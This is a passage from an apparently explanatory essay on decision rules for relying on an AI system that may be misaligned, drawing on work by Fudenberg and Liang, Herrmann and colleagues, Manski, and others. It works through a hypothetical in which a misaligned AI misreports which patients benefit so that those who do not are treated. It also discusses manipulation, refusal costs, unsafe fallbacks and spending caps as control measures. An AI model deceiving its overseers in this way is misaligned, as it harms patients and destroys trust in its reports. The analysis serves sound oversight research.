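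Suppose 40 per cent of patients would benefit from a treatment, and the AI sees an attribute that 40 per cent of all the patients have. In the best case, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who benefit, and the designer gains 0.4 by treating them. A misaligned AI could instead report that nobody with the attribute benefits and that two thirds of the others do. Two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report fits the known total. The designer then treats the 60 per cent who don't benefit and loses 0.6.

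The designer chooses attributes to maximise

$$\alpha \cdot (\text{worst payoff}) + (1-\alpha) \cdot (\text{best payoff}),$$

which is Hurwicz's rule. Here $\alpha$ can be the probability that the AI is misaligned. For the group in the example, the best choice is one of three:

| Share of patients the attribute singles out | Best payoff | Worst payoff | Best choice when $\alpha$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
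| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

The middle option works because a misaligned AI can no longer get the larger group treated. That would require at least half of the remaining 80 per cent to benefit, which is more than the known total allows. If fewer than a third or more than two thirds of a group would benefit, the middle option disappears, and the designer gives the AI full scope when $\alpha$ is below one half and no information when it is above.

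These thresholds assume that a wrongly treated patient loses as much as a rightly treated one gains. If the loss counts $K$ times as much, the threshold for a group in which 30 per cent would benefit is $1/(1+K)$. At $K = 10$ the designer should shut the AI out once the chance of misalignment exceeds 9 per cent, and at $K = 102$ once it exceeds about 1 per cent.

A designer who can also limit how much the attributes reveal does better. Fudenberg and Liang show that, when at most a third of the group would benefit, the best attributes can prove that someone needs treatment but not that someone doesn't, so a misaligned AI can't pick out patients who are certain not to benefit. If 30 per cent would benefit and $\alpha$ is one half, the designer lets the AI select about 16 per cent of patients. This gains 0.16 if the AI is aligned and loses 0.11 if it is misaligned, so some reliance is worthwhile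 even when the two are equally likely.

In a revised version of the model, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) let the designer fix how many people in each group receive treatment. An institution can check that number more easily than individual decisions. In the example above, a fixed rate of 40 per cent would stop the AI from getting 60 per cent of patients treated. The designer relies on the AI first in groups where close to half would benefit, since existing knowledge is least useful there. The designer extends its use to more predictable groups only when willing to accept more risk.

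The model's worst case assumes that the misaligned AI knows everything and wants to do harm, and that the attributes happen to give it the most scope to do so. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment and repeated decisions for future work. An AI that wants something slightly different from its designer would usually do less damage than the model assumes, so $\alpha$ should not include every system with an imperfect goal.

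Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) use expected value to analyze those intermediate cases in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They prove that a person should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if, on learning the agent's preferences, the person would come to share them almost exactly. Delegating one kind of decision requires less agreement. For example, people sensibly hire financial advisers who charge more than they would like, because the adviser's skill is worth more than the fee.

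Delegation also changes which decisions arise. A capable AI has options that a person lacks. Some are valuable, and others, such as sophisticated manipulation, are dangerous. Herrmann and colleagues therefore compare the decisions the person would face alone with those the AI would face. This is a reason to delegate task by task and judge $K$ separately for each task, since an error in sorting email does far less harm than an error in moving money.

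### What caution costs

A high $K$ reduces expected harm but can greatly increase the expected loss from missed benefit. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives an example based on a trial with 145 people for each of two treatments that either succeed or fail. Choosing the treatment with the better average has a maximum regret of 0.01, while a 5 per cent test has a maximum regret of 0.05. For 1,000 future patients, the test raises the largest expected loss from missed benefit from about 10 successes to 50, and lowers the largest expected loss from harm from about 10 successes to half of one.

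Strict standards also require larger trials. Manski describes a melanoma trial that compared removing patients' lymph nodes with observing them. The investigators had accepted a 17 per cent chance of missing a 5-percentage-point difference in survival, which implies an acceptable regret of $0.17 \times 0.05 = 0.0085$. The trial enrolled 1,939 patients, but 488 would have been enough to keep regret that low under a measure of welfare that also counted a common side effect of the surgery.

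Caution can lower the quality of a language model's output. When Xu and colleagues added a pessimistic reward model to a KL penalty, they got worse summaries. But they measured this loss on harmless summaries, not on tasks where an overrated answer could do damage.

Unnecessary refusals are another loss, and a refusal policy implies a value of $K$ just as a significance test does. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests of some kind would lead to 100 units of harm if answered, and answering each of the others would do 1 unit of good. Refusing all of them makes sense only if $K$ is above about 10. A refusal rate alone can't show whether that policy is too strict, because it doesn't measure the value of the lost answers or the harm prevented.

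Some caution is a wish for more evidence, but a rule that only allows adopting or rejecting a policy leaves no way to act on that wish. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, add the option of paying for another study before deciding. Under minimax regret, the planner adopts a policy after strongly positive results, rejects it after strongly negative ones and pays for a study when results fall in between. They calculate the highest price at which the study is still worthwhile.

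They applied this to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a \$10 million rollout and follow-up studies as precise as the originals. Another study was worth almost nothing for most programmes but a great deal for a few, so the median break-even price was about \$3,500 while the mean was \$310,000. Under the rule, another study was worth \$500,000 in three cases. The calculation leaves out benefits lost while waiting, so it suits decisions where a short delay does little harm.

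### When the fallback is not safe

We have so far assumed that the fallback is worth exactly 0. Manski argues that placing the burden of proof on a new treatment is reasonable only if the old one is known to work well. Standard care for COVID-19 in early 2020 was not known to work well.

AI systems can also cause harm by declining to act or by stopping. A coding agent that declines to install an update may leave a security hole open. A fallback such as stopping may be safe at the start of a task but dangerous in the middle of it. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database can leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never started, and a self-driving car that stops when it is uncertain may do so in fast traffic.

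Suppose the fallback could be worth anything from −10 to 0, while the new action is still worth between −4 and +6 whatever the fallback is worth. The missed benefit can now reach 16. At $K = 10$, the weighted share for the new action rises from 13 to 29 per cent. Without mixing, the choice switches at $K = 4$ instead of 1.5.

Even this may favour the fallback too much, because it gives extra weight to harm caused by acting but not to harm caused by holding back. Whether that is right is a moral question. The medical principle of doing no harm treats killing a patient who would have lived as worse than failing to save one who would have died. A developer might adopt a similar principle because users didn't agree to the risk, or because the system's mistakes harm other people. But if only outcomes matter, a company hacked through an unpatched hole is as badly off as one damaged to the same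 extent by a bad patch, so both losses should get the same weight.

### Losses with no known limit

Every calculation above used a finite worst case. The table shows what happens to the rules when there is no finite worst case and the fallback is certain to be worth 0.

| Rule | Loss has no limit, gain is at most 6 | Neither has a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Fallback | Fallback |
| Maximax | New action | New action |
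| Hurwicz, with some weight on each extreme | Fallback | No answer |
| Minimax regret, for any $K$ above 0 | Fallback | No answer |
| Expected value | Depends on the probabilities | Depends on the probabilities |

In the first case, minimax regret gives the same answer as maximin for every $K$. In the second, every share of cases has unlimited regret, so the rule can't rank the shares.

Expected value still works if large losses become unlikely fast enough. If a loss ten times as large is always twenty times less likely, each tenfold increase in size adds half as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total is finite. If it is only five times less likely, each increase adds twice as much as the one before, and the total has no limit. Data rarely settle which case applies, because nobody has seen the losses that matter most.

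Lower confidence bounds have the same weakness. After 100 trials without a disaster, a disaster rate of up to about 3 per cent is still plausible at the 95 per cent level. If a disaster does 1,000 units of harm, the action's expected loss from disasters could be as high as 30 units per use. If the harm has no limit, the expected loss has no limit either, and the pessimist must use the fallback. Opocher notes that Manski's regret guarantee for trials likewise assumes outcomes within a known interval, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to the interval's width.

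Epanomeritakis and Viviano need only a finite limit, which the planner doesn't have to know. Their estimates are unbiased with normal errors, so a very harmful policy would almost certainly look bad in the trial. If a policy's true effect is five standard errors below zero, the estimate will be positive less than once in a million trials. But an action that usually works and occasionally causes a disaster could still look good, because a short trial will probably contain no disasters.

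Developers can sometimes set a limit on an agent's losses instead of estimating one. If an agent can gain at most 6 and can lose only money, a spending cap of 100 gives it a weighted share of 0.6 per cent at $K = 10$. A cap of 1 raises the share to 38 per cent. The cap limits only spending, so an agent that can also send emails or delete files needs separate limits on those actions.
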